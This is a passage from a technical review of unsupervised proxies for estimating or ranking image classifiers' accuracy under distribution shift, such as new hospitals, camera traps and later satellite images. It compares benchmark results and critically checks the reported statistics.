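| Printed averages | 0.627 | 0.360 | 0.267 |
| Without MDE | 0.763 | 0.434 | 0.329 |

The printed averages therefore understate the gap between corruptions and natural shifts. About a fifth of the corrected gap comes from the three subgroup datasets. Changing the sign does not fix MDE on every dataset, since its correlation would then be negative on the other six, including −0.535 on CheXpert. Without target labels, a user could not know whether a higher MDE score there meant higher or lower accuracy. The main chart in the published version is unaffected because it shows only the other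 nine proxies.

DoC may also have done worse than it should, since Yu and colleagues describe it without source accuracy. The drop in confidence alone ranks classifiers by how well their confidence holds up, and the classifier that ranks first may not be the most accurate. Suppose classifier A has a source accuracy of 0.95 and loses 0.15 in confidence, while classifier B has a source accuracy of 0.80 and loses 0.10. The drop alone ranks B first. Subtracting the drop from source accuracy gives estimates of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, which ranks A first.

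The correlations fit the definition of DoC without source accuracy added, though they don't prove that the team ranked classifiers that way. On CINIC-10, DoC's correlation is −0.075. Miller and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted accuracy on CINIC-10 almost perfectly across a much wider pool of classifiers, so a score that included it would probably have done better. The 0.958 correlation on ImageNet-V2 fits either definition, because more accurate classifiers may also lose less confidence. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, the DoC that did best on natural shifts was a complete estimate of accuracy, so the low correlations here are not good evidence against it.

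ODP-Bench does not include plain source accuracy among its ten proxies, so its results don't show how much ATC and agreement gain from using the target images. Both use source accuracy in their formulas, and both give a nearly perfect ranking on ImageNet-V2, where source accuracy alone predicts target accuracy very well.

### Different winners in across-dataset tests

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* reports that the nuclear norm is more effective than ATC and DoC across many architectures and datasets. In ODP-Bench, however, ATC has a higher correlation than the nuclear norm on 22 of the 29 datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also reports that scores combining confidence with the spread of predictions, such as the nuclear norm and COT, follow accuracy most closely, and that ATC and DoC can degrade under shift. Its natural ImageNet shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch,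 ImageNet-Rendition and ObjectNet. In ODP-Bench, ATC ranks ahead of both the nuclear norm and COT on all four.

The most likely reason is the kind of test. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* describes correlations across multiple test sets. ODP-Bench tests across models, where a network that gives extreme probabilities to everything can get a higher nuclear norm than a more accurate but less confident one. ATC sets a separate threshold for each classifier, which removes some of these differences in confidence between models.

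In the across-dataset tests of Xie and colleagues, MaNo had the highest average $R^2$ on PACS of the five proxies compared earlier, at 0.891. In ODP-Bench its rank correlation on PACS is 0.489, the lowest of the nine proxies other than MDE. Part of the difference may come from using rank correlation instead of $R^2$. For MaNo on the photographs of Office-Home, Yu and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.912 but a rank correlation of 0.475, because a few classifiers with accuracies below 40 per cent determined the fitted line.

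### Picking the best classifiers, and how they were trained

The order of the poor classifiers hardly matters to a hospital that is buying only one. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues look only at the top of the ranking. On ImageNet-A, where most of the 109 networks do badly, MaNo had a rank correlation of 0.417 (the main results give 0.209). Yet nine of its top eleven networks were among the true best eleven, and it ordered its top eleven with a correlation of 0.927. By contrast, ATC's correlation on one NICO++ split was 0.952 over the whole pool but only 0.455 among its top ten. Since the pool has five copies of each kind of classifier, this low figure may reflect near ties, in which case choosing the wrong one would barely reduce accuracy.

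The classifiers' pretraining also affects how well the proxies work. On PACS, Yu and colleagues compared supervised pretraining with MoCo, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns by matching images to text. The correlations of ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT were lowest under supervised pretraining, higher under MoCo and highest under CLIP, while agreement did best under supervised pretraining. The team suggests that networks pretrained without class labels are less overconfident.

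They also found that all of the four best proxies except ATC ranked the ViT-B/16 classifiers less well than the ResNet-50 ones, and they take this as a sign that larger models are harder to assess. Both findings rest on very few kinds of classifier. Within one kind of pretraining, a ranking on PACS covers only ten classifiers, five copies of each architecture, so the correlation depends heavily on which architecture the proxy ranks higher. The two architectures also differ in design, so the gap between them may not be due to size.

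The training method can matter about as much as the choice of proxy. When the team trained the PACS classifiers with RSC, which is meant to help them cope with new styles, MaNo's correlation rose from 0.489 to 0.788. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, COTT's rose from 0.636 to 0.831. The average over all ten proxies rose much less, from 0.553 with ordinary training to between 0.569 and 0.620 with the four alternatives.

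## New hospitals and laboratories

In Camelyon17, the benchmark most like the hospital's problem, the task is to classify whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumour. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, divided 455,954 patches from five hospitals so that no training patches come from the test hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, which scanners they use and which patients they treat, so healthy tissue can look pale at one and dark at another. *WILDS* includes only shifts that lower accuracy substantially, so many real changes of hospital may be less damaging than the one in Camelyon17.

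RxRx1, from the same collection, contains microscope images of cells, and the classifier must identify the genetic change made to them, with 1,139 possible classes. Laboratories run such experiments in batches, and images from two batches can look different even when the cells had the same treatment. The test images come from batches not used in training.

### The same proxies on slides and cells

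Yu and colleagues ran their ten proxies on both datasets. The table gives the rank correlations beside those for CIFAR-10-C. It omits MDE, whose sign the benchmark apparently reverses.

| Proxy | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COT | 0.980 | 0.796 | 0.885 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.863 |
| COTT | 0.990 | 0.668 | 0.979 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.632 | 0.882 |
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.296 | 0.983 |
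| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.056 | −0.356 |
| DoC | 0.884 | −0.506 | −0.738 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.818 | −0.513 | −0.538 |
| Agreement | 0.991 | −0.637 | 0.979 |

Of the nine proxies, agreement is the best on CIFAR-10-C and the worst on Camelyon17, where a hospital that used it to choose a classifier would tend to pick one of the less accurate ones.

Sampling noise in the measured accuracies can't explain this. With 85,054 test patches, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.17 points if the patches are independent. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the true error is higher, but Miller and colleagues found networks that differed by tens of points on this dataset. The pool has 30 architectures. The text describes one network for each, but the benchmark's total of 1,444 models only adds up with 90 per dataset, so there are probably three copies of each. With 30 classifiers,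 an uninformative proxy would have a correlation beyond 0.36 in either direction about one time in twenty. ATC's 0.296 could therefore be chance, but agreement's −0.637 almost certainly isn't.

Part of the explanation is that Camelyon17 lacks the linear relationship between source and target accuracy on which the agreement method relies. But that should only pull the correlation towards zero. The negative value suggests that the less accurate classifiers agreed with each other more. DoC and neighbourhood invariance, which also give higher scores to steady predictions, have negative correlations too.

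This pattern could arise if the weaker classifiers call nearly every patch from the new hospital healthy. They would then agree with each other, and small alterations to a patch would not change their answers. This is a guess, but it would also explain why COT does well. Suppose that half the patches show tumour at both the old and the new hospitals, and that classifier A calls 50 per cent of the new patches tumour while classifier B calls only 10 per cent tumour. B must miss at least 40 tumour patches in every 100 patches. If both classifiers are fully confident, COT estimates an error of 40 per cent for B and zero for A. The estimate for A may be far too optimistic, but COT still detects B's high error. As on CheXpert, the calculation would go wrong if the class proportions changed.

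On RxRx1, agreement and ATC rank the classifiers almost perfectly, while DoC does even worse than on Camelyon17, probably because this version of DoC leaves out source accuracy. With 1,139 classes, some networks may classify only a small share of the source images correctly, and if a network's confidence is already low on those images, it can't fall much. Including source accuracy would probably not help on Camelyon17, where it is a weak predictor of accuracy at the new hospital.

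"Biomedical shift" is therefore too broad a category for judging a proxy. Someone who validated agreement on new batches of cells would have had no reason to expect trouble on tissue from a new hospital, where its correlation is 1.6 lower. The dispersion score is the only one of the ten proxies that exceeds 0.7 on all three of Camelyon17, RxRx1 and CheXpert, but it did poorly on several of the non-medical shifts.

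### Six chest X-ray models and one new hospital

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) studies almost exactly the hospital's first question. It ranks six foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of images with text, by how well they will detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a new institution. Five are medical models (BioMedCLIP, CheXzero, CXR-CLIP, MedCLIP and MedImageInsight), and the sixth, CLIP, is general-purpose. The labelled source is one of three American collections, MIMIC-CXR, NIH ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert. The target is always PadChest, which none of the six models was pretrained on.

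Their proxy builds on an earlier method called SUDO, and works as follows for each model:

1. Compute the probability of pneumonia for every target X-ray, and sort the X-rays into 5, 10 or 20 equal bins from lowest to highest.
2. For one bin, label all its X-rays healthy, add as many pneumonia cases from the source, and train a simple classifier on the mixture.
3. Label the same X-rays as pneumonia instead, add healthy source cases, and train a second classifier.
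4. Test both on held-out source X-rays and subtract the second result from the first.

If the bin contains only healthy patients, the first classifier has sensible labels to learn from and the second has healthy patients in both classes, so the difference is large. If half the patients in the bin are ill, both sets of labels are about equally wrong and the difference is near zero. A model that separates ill from healthy patients well should have many bins with large differences. The final score, AURCC, is the area under the curve of the average size of the differences as bins are added from the outermost towards the middle. Because the score uses only the size of the differences, a model that sorted the patients exactly backwards would score as well as one that sorted them correctly.

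The team compared the ranking by AURCC with the ranking by true AUC on the target. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. In the "zero-shot" rows below, each model compares X-rays with written descriptions and has no training on the source. In the "probe" rows, the team added a small network on top of each model and trained it on the source labels. The last column ranks the models by their AUC on held-out source X-rays and uses no target images.

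| Source | Use of the model | AURCC, 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | zero-shot | 0.886 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR | probe | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | zero-shot | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| NIH | probe | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | zero-shot | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| CheXpert | probe | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

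With six models, the formula for rank correlation becomes

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{35}.$$

Swapping two adjacent models gives each a rank difference of 1, so the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.943. No value between 0.943 and 1 is possible. Two separate swaps give 0.886, and moving one model two places gives 0.829. The repeated 0.943 in the probe rows therefore means one swapped pair each time. Larrea and colleagues report that the swapped models had similar true AUCs, so choosing the wrong one would lower the AUC only slightly.

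Of the 720 possible orders of six models, six have a correlation of at least 0.943, so a random ranking would do this well one time in 120. This is decent evidence that AURCC carries some information, but weaker evidence that it can choose among medical models, because CLIP predictably came last in all three probe scenarios. With CLIP fixed in last place, a random order of the other five has an expected correlation of 0.43 and reaches at least 0.943 one time in 24. The rows are also not separate confirmations, since they share the same six models and target hospital.

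Six models are too few to show whether AURCC beats source AUC. Source AUC ranks the models better in three of the six rows, AURCC in two, and they tie in one. In the NIH probe row, which favours AURCC, a change in one model's rank could account for the difference between 0.943 and 0.829.

Larrea and colleagues argue that AURCC is most useful when there are few labelled source X-rays. To test this, they reduced the held-out source set and repeated each comparison 20 times, with probes and ten bins. With 50 held-out X-rays from CheXpert, the average correlation was 0.880 for AURCC and 0.706 for source AUC. With 50 from MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.683 for AURCC and 0.605 for source AUC, and with 100 from NIH, it was 0.911 and 0.749. But they left the training part of the source at full size. In the MIMIC-CXR test, about 30,000 labelled X-rays were still available for training, and a developer with that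 many would hold out more than 50. CheXpert is a fairer example of scarcity because it had only 563 labelled X-rays in all, and AURCC had the higher correlation there at every held-out size.

A second control makes the test easier than real use. The team removed X-rays from the target until its share of pneumonia cases matched the source's. They say the method doesn't require this step, but a hospital without labels couldn't do it, and the results don't show how well AURCC would work when pneumonia is more common, as in a bad winter. The study also didn't test corrupted X-rays or any other target-based proxy, so it can't show whether ATC or COT would have ranked the six models better.

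### Altered scans and scans from other machines

MOVAL, a software tool for monitoring medical classifiers, comes with a test that does set the two kinds of shift side by side on the same task. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, start from the observation that a classifier trained on unbalanced classes is not equally overconfident in all its answers. They therefore calibrate each predicted class separately. For DoC, the correction for class $j$ is the average confidence of the source examples that the classifier assigns to $j$, minus the share of them that it gets right:

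$$d_j=\mathrm{AC}_{S,j}-\mathrm{Acc}_{S,j}.$$

The class-wise version then subtracts the $d_j$ of the predicted class from each target image's confidence. For example, a skin classifier might be overconfident by 2 points when it predicts "mole" and by 20 when it predicts "melanoma", and a tenth of its source predictions might be melanoma. Ordinary DoC would subtract 3.8 points at every clinic. At a clinic where half the predictions are melanoma, the class-wise version would subtract 11 points on average, which is the right correction if the overconfidence within each class has not changed.

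Li and colleagues extend temperature scaling and ATC in the same way and combine several calibrated scores into an ensemble. They report six tasks and 6,572 test settings. The shifts listed in their results total only 449 (421 artificial and 28 real), so the 6,572 settings must count most of them repeatedly, perhaps for different metrics or training methods.

Three of the tasks are segmentation, in which a network marks the outline of an organ or lesion pixel by pixel. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the network's region and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. For each task, the team altered source scans with 65 or 83 programmed transformations of shape, appearance and noise, and collected real scans from other sites or machines. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points, of the estimated Dice score, first on the altered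 scans and then on the real ones. Every row except the last uses the highest class probability as the confidence score.

| Estimate | Heart | Prostate | Brain lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated confidence | 17.8 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 18.9 | 23.2 / 51.8 |
| Ordinary ATC | 6.5 / 7.8 | 3.5 / 5.2 | 15.3 / 40.5 |
| Class-wise temperature scaling | 5.1 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 7.4 | 4.4 / 34.4 |
| Class-wise DoC | 5.6 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 9.5 | 4.3 / 33.9 |
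| Class-wise ATC | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 2.7 | 2.3 / 28.8 |
| Ensemble | 4.3 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 25.5 |

For the heart and the prostate, the ensemble was at least as accurate on real scans as on altered ones, but for brain lesions left by strokes, its error was 12 times as large on real scans. The paper's summary figure for three-dimensional segmentation, 7.7 points, is close to the plain average of 1.7, 1.6, 2.1 and 25.5, but not to any of the four values.

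The altered scans only sometimes predicted which method would be best on real scans. For the heart, the order of the three class-wise methods reversed on real scans, with DoC moving from last to first, though the differences were small and there were only four real sites. For the prostate, temperature scaling fell from first of the three to well behind ATC. For the brain lesions, the order hardly changed. A class-wise ATC variant with a different confidence score had the lowest error on both altered and real brain scans, but its error rose from 1.8 points to 16.8, so a developer could have used the altered scans to choose the method but not to predict how wrong its estimates would be.

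The altered brain scans were an unusually easy test because the team made them from the same validation scans they had used to fit the calibration, so the patients and their lesions were the same. The real test used 565 scans from 12 other machines. Stroke lesions also vary in size and position far more than hearts or prostates do, and changing a scan's brightness or noise does not change the lesion. This may be why only the brain task went so badly wrong. Li and colleagues list an unchanged patient population among the conditions for good estimates, but the patients at a new hospital will often be different.

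They recommend labelling a small sample or reviewing cases by hand when the confidence scores disagree strongly. That check could easily miss a bad estimate here, because the scores can agree and still be wrong. On the real brain scans, class-wise ATC was off by 28.7 or 28.8 points with each of the four scores they tried. With only two classes, "lesion" and "not lesion", three of the four (highest probability, entropy and a score called Doctor) always rank the pixels in the same order, so their agreement provides no extra evidence.

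For classification, the artificial and real shifts were tested on different tasks. For networks trained on unbalanced classes, the ensemble's accuracy estimates were off by 2.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on corrupted CIFAR-100. On skin lesions from seven other collections, they were off by 3.9 points. Here too, a confidence score chosen on corrupted CIFAR-10 would have been the wrong choice for the real shift. With ordinary ATC, the energy score had the largest error of the four on corrupted CIFAR-10 (6.2 points, against about 4 for the others) but the smallest on skin lesions (4.9 points, against 7.4 or more). The team also chose a different combination of methods for each task's ensemble. If they used the test results to choose, the errors at a new hospital would probably be somewhat larger than these.

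### Ranking segmentation models

MOVAL estimates how well one network will perform. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) rank several networks in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, using only real transfers between datasets. Their proxy adds mild noise to each target image, or randomly switches off parts of the network, and measures how much of the region the network marks stays the same. This is close to neighbourhood invariance, except that it ignores the background, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.

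| Proxy | Mitochondria, 15 models | Cell nuclei, 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four versions) | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Dispersion score | −0.07 | −0.29 |

These are rank correlations averaged over four target datasets for each task. They are nearly the opposite of the results on Camelyon17, where dispersion did well and neighbourhood invariance had a correlation of −0.513. A hospital therefore could not choose a proxy for outlining tissue by how well it worked for classifying tissue. On jaw scans from another institution, with eight models and 42 kinds of structure, consistency again did best, with overall correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.50 for dispersion and 0.28 for the nuclear norm.

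Talks and colleagues also report that poor models can be consistent. Some were very consistent because they marked the whole image or none of it. The weaker tumour classifiers discussed above may have behaved the same way. Others, after further training on unlabelled target images, consistently marked the wrong structures, and on one mitochondria dataset the correlation fell to 0.24. Talks and colleagues suggest comparing the models' predictions with each other to find the collapsed ones.

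Tests with no change of hospital can also produce high correlations. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.956 between estimated and true Dice scores over six datasets, but it tested on held-out images from the same datasets. The 20 networks compared were snapshots of a single training run, saved every five epochs (passes through the training data). Early snapshots are usually much worse than late ones, so a proxy can get a high correlation just by distinguishing a barely trained network from a finished one, much as it can by distinguishing corruption severity 1 from severity 5.

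## New places, cameras and years

A classifier can lose accuracy when its images come from later years or new places. The WILDS collection has a dataset for each case. FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images from more than 200 countries, and the classifier assigns each image to one of 62 kinds of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained on 76,863 images from 2002–2013 and tested on 22,108 from 2016–2018. iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. One of its 182 classes is for photographs with no animal. The training photographs come from 243 cameras and the test photographs from 48 others.

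To measure what the shift costs, Koh and colleagues also tested each network on held-out images from the training years or the training cameras.

| Dataset and measure | Same years or cameras | New years or cameras |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, however rare. For each species, it combines the share of its pictures that the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that species. Koh and colleagues make it the main measure because rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor. Most label-free proxies estimate accuracy, so even a perfect one would show a fall of only 4 points at the new cameras, where macro F1 fell by a third.

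### Corruptions and satellite images in the same experiments

Garg and colleagues ran across-dataset tests of ATC and competing methods on corrupted images, re-collected images and FMoW, but not on iWildCam. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for a DenseNet-121, averaged over four training runs, with temperature scaling on the source data.

| Estimate | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, new test set | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, natural | FMoW | RxRx1 |
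|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 11.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| DoC, direct subtraction | 11.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Reweighting | 10.2 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Disagreement of two copies | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| ATC with confidence | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| ATC with entropy | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Reweighting sorts the source examples into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and averages these accuracies, weighting each bin by its share of the target images. The natural ImageNet sets are ImageNet-Sketch and three versions of ImageNet-V2.

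Every method except AC has a smaller error on FMoW than on corrupted CIFAR-10, although natural shifts are usually found to be harder. The size of an error also depends on how far accuracy falls, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean that a shift is easier. The new CIFAR-10 test set, for example, is a mild shift, on which Deng and colleagues' classifier lost 6.6 points. If Garg and colleagues' networks lost about as much, the errors of AC and DoC there are nearly as large as the error from assuming that accuracy had not fallen.

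FMoW allows a similar check. Its 12 target sets cover two periods, 2013–2015 and 2016–2017, with one set for each whole period and one for each of five regions within it. Koh and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture, which scored 61.2 per cent on validation images from the training years. Assuming that accuracy for all 12 sets would have been wrong by about 6 points or slightly more on average. Treating disagreement as the error rate is hardly better. DoC and reweighting reduce the estimation error by about a quarter, and ATC reduces it by about half.

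On RxRx1, ATC's advantage almost disappears. With a ResNet-50, confidence-based ATC and plain AC both have an error of 5.2 points. RxRx1 has only three target sets, and one comes from the training batches, so the average understates the error on new batches.

The AC result on FMoW is probably a chance effect of calibration. Temperature scaling reduced its error from 33.5 to 12.8 points, but the scaled error had a standard deviation of 12.1 over the four runs. Those numbers are consistent with three runs with errors near 6 points and a fourth in which temperature scaling had no effect. The ResNet-50 had an error of only 5.0 points.

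A developer who chose the best proxy on corrupted images would have picked ATC, which was also best on FMoW. Disagreement was the best of the other methods on both corrupted suites, but it came fifth of the six on FMoW and last on RxRx1. On ImageNet, the confidence version of ATC had about half the error of the entropy version on corrupted images, but more than twice its error on natural ones. The ranking of the two versions also reversed for the ResNet-50.

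Garg and colleagues found their largest errors when a familiar class contained new varieties. They used the BREEDS datasets, in which each class covers several ImageNet categories. A "dog" class, for example, might cover several breeds. They tested each network on 99 target sets, 95 of them corrupted, first with the categories it had seen in training and then with new ones.

| Dataset | ATC with entropy, familiar / new | DoC, familiar / new |
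|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 4.2 / 11.4 | 10.1 / 25.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 / 18.3 | 15.6 / 29.3 |
| Entity-13 | 4.2 / 6.6 | 10.5 / 21.2 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 / 10.6 | 13.5 / 25.4 |

The image alterations are the same in both tests, so the extra error must come from the new varieties. This matters for new places because a school or a house in another region may look like a new variety of a familiar class. Fitting a regression for DoC on the familiar varieties reduced its error on the new ones, for example from 24.3 to 13.7 points on Living-17. ATC with confidence still had a lower error on three of the four datasets, without any fitting.

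### Ranking classifiers on later images and at new cameras

The across-model results come from Yu and colleagues, who used FMoW, iWildCam and TerraInc. TerraInc has 24,330 wildlife photographs in ten classes from four camera locations. They trained on three of the locations and tested on the fourth. The table gives rank correlations and again omits MDE because its sign appears to be reversed.

| Proxy | FMoW | iWildCam | TerraInc | ImageNet-Vid |
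|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.964 | 0.669 | 0.370 | −0.095 |
| COTT | 0.955 | 0.618 | −0.062 | 0.737 |
| Agreement | 0.859 | 0.508 | 0.422 | 0.654 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.716 | 0.103 | 0.440 | 0.712 |
| COT | 0.681 | 0.190 | −0.122 | 0.743 |
| Dispersion score | 0.678 | 0.273 | 0.438 | 0.648 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.299 | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.556 |
| DoC | 0.172 | 0.341 | 0.282 | −0.690 |
| MaNo | −0.305 | 0.023 | −0.067 | 0.606 |

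ATC ranks the classifiers slightly better on FMoW than on CIFAR-10-C, where its correlation is 0.951. This is some of the best evidence that a proxy can work under a realistic natural shift. But Miller and colleagues found that source accuracy alone also predicts accuracy on these later images almost perfectly, so a developer might have done as well by picking the classifier that scored best on the old images.

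DoC's 0.172 looks inconsistent with its fairly good estimates in Garg and colleagues' tests, but the benchmark's version apparently leaves out source accuracy.

None of the proxies reaches a correlation of 0.7 on iWildCam or TerraInc. ATC comes close on iWildCam with 0.669, which is very unlikely to be luck with 30 architectures in the pool. An ecologist who used ATC to choose a classifier would probably avoid the worst ones. On TerraInc, the best proxy reaches 0.44. Each TerraInc ranking compares only six kinds of classifier, so the order of the proxies there means little, but none of them looks useful.

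Yu and colleagues list the shift in ImageNet-Vid as "time", but the dataset consists of continuous video frames. Neighbouring frames differ in pose, blur and position, but the objects in them haven't aged, so ImageNet-Vid doesn't test how well a classifier holds up over the years. The best proxy on ImageNet-Vid is COT, which ranks only fifth on FMoW. ATC, the best proxy on FMoW, has no useful correlation on ImageNet-Vid.

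### Why camera sites may be harder

A change of viewpoint alone doesn't seem to make the proxies fail. Yu and colleagues group ObjectNet with iWildCam and TerraInc under "camera location" because it shows objects from unusual angles. The nine proxies average 0.763 on ObjectNet and 0.363 on iWildCam. The comparison is rough because the two pools of classifiers differ, but the lower average on iWildCam may be because a new camera trap also brings different animals and a different background.

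The animals differ a great deal between cameras. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, counted the classes that appear at each of the 323 cameras. No camera has more than 24 of the 182 classes, and half have fewer than five. Proxies that reward a wide spread of predictions will go wrong if someone uses them to compare cameras. Suppose a classifier is always right and fully confident, and $m$ equally common classes appear at a camera with at least 182 pictures. Its normalised nuclear norm is

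$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{182}},$$

which is 0.17 for a camera with five classes and 0.36 for one with 24. The score has doubled and the accuracy is 100 per cent at both. COT would go wrong too, as it did on the single-class targets in ODP-Bench.

The iWildCam ranking pools all 48 test cameras, so missing classes matter less than they would at a single site. Class proportions still change, because one camera can contribute thousands of pictures and another only one. That change may be part of why the nuclear norm's score falls from 0.716 on FMoW to 0.103 on iWildCam, but it can't be the whole explanation, because COTT also assumes stable proportions and does nearly as well as ATC.

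Backgrounds are a second difficulty. A fixed camera photographs the same trees every day, and if most of its animal photos show one species, a network can learn to recognize the trees instead of the animal. Koh and colleagues suspect that their networks learned such links between species and places. A proxy can sometimes still work when this happens. Garg and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one misleading one, that ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct if the only change is how often the misleading feature indicates the wrong class.

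A hypothetical classifier shows why, and also how the guarantee fails. In its source photographs, 80 per cent of the animals appear against their usual background, and it classifies all of those correctly. It misclassifies half of the other 20 per cent, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. ATC must therefore set its threshold so that 10 per cent of the photographs score below it. Assume that these all have unusual backgrounds, so that half of the photographs with unusual backgrounds fall below the threshold.

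| New camera, 60 per cent unusual backgrounds | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Still wrong on half of the unusual ones | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong on 80 per cent of them, but unsure of only half | 52% | 70% |

In the first row, errors and unsure predictions increase together. In the second, the new site makes the animals themselves harder to recognise, but the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect this. Both probably happen at real camera sites, because lighting, vegetation and camera angle change along with the background.

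Labels from some new cameras may also fail to show whether a proxy works at others. Koh and colleagues set aside 32 further cameras for validation, assigned at random, and the same networks scored 62.7 per cent there and 71.6 per cent on the 48 test cameras. Part of that gap comes from a smaller share of empty pictures in the validation set. Irie and colleagues compared two ways of choosing when to stop training. The first gave an accuracy of 66.6 per cent on the validation cameras and the second 64.1, but on the test cameras the second was slightly ahead, at 69.0 to 68.6. This is only one comparison, and the effect was less clear on FMoW, but it suggests that a proxy which works at one group of new cameras may need testing again at the next.

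Checking a proxy on each camera separately would be noisy. The median camera has 194 pictures, so an accuracy near 72 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the cameras shoot in bursts and pictures from one burst are nearly alike.

### Separating years from regions

FMoW is the only one of these datasets with dated images from several regions, and its accuracies show how closely shifts in time and region can interact. All five regions appear in the training data, so the dataset tests new locations only within familiar regions.

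| Region | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

Africa was one of the two easiest regions on the old images and became by far the hardest on the new ones. Lack of training data can't be the whole reason, because Oceania has the fewest training images and lost much less accuracy. Koh and colleagues point out that Africa's mix of land uses differs strongly from that of other regions, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes. But this difference would explain a fall over time only if the mix within Africa also changed. They also suggest that Africa's buildings may have changed more over the period than buildings elsewhere.

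Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with ones from 2013–2018 to check whether the later images were simply harder. Accuracy on the later test images rose from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent on average, and from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent in the worst region, so about two-thirds of the loss came from training on old data. A new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014 doesn't seem to be responsible for the loss, because accuracy declined gradually, without a sharp drop that year. By 2017 it was down to 48.1 per cent.

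A proxy for long-term monitoring would have to follow that gradual decline, and there is little evidence that any proxy can. Yu and colleagues rank classifiers on all the later images together. Garg and colleagues have separate target sets for periods and regions, but their table gives only the average error over all 12. ATC's average error is 2.7 points, or about 32 points in total across the 12 sets, so it could have missed most of the 37-point fall in Africa after 2016 if it was almost exact on the other 11. This is unlikely, but a warning would have been most valuable in Africa.

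*Suitability Filter* (2025) proposes a statistical test that decides, without labels, whether a classifier is at least as accurate on a user's data as on its labelled test data, rather than estimating its accuracy. Nearly 29,000 experiments on FMoW compared the test's decisions with the truth. Accuracy had fallen by at least 3 points in about 8,400 of them, and the test decided correctly in all of these.

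That is encouraging for a hospital that wants to notice bad months, but a filter that rejected every dataset would also have been right all 8,400 times. A filter's value depends just as much on how often it approves data on which the classifier is still accurate. The experiments also use only three trained copies of the model, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent tests. They don't isolate the effect of time either, because they combine data from the training years with shifted data.

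## What explains the gap between corruptions and natural shifts

ATC ranked classifiers almost perfectly on later satellite images but poorly on images from TerraInc's new camera locations, although both shifts are natural. Most proxies also did badly on TinyImageNet-C, whose images are corrupted. Whether a shift is corrupted or natural therefore leaves a good deal unexplained about how well proxies work.

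Whatever causes the gap, the same limit applies to every proxy. Garg and colleagues prove that, even with full knowledge of the labelled source distribution and unlimited unlabelled target images, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the data and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation $p_T(y\mid x)$ between image and label. That relation also determines the best possible predictor for the target, so without assumptions, finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor.

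### Identical pictures, different accuracies

A small invented example contains the core of the proof. Suppose every X-ray either has a shadow or doesn't, and the classifier labels every X-ray with a shadow as pneumonia. The counts are out of 100 X-rays.

| | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | No shadow, healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital (source) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80% |
| New hospital, if covariate shift | 35 | 35 | 30 | 65% |
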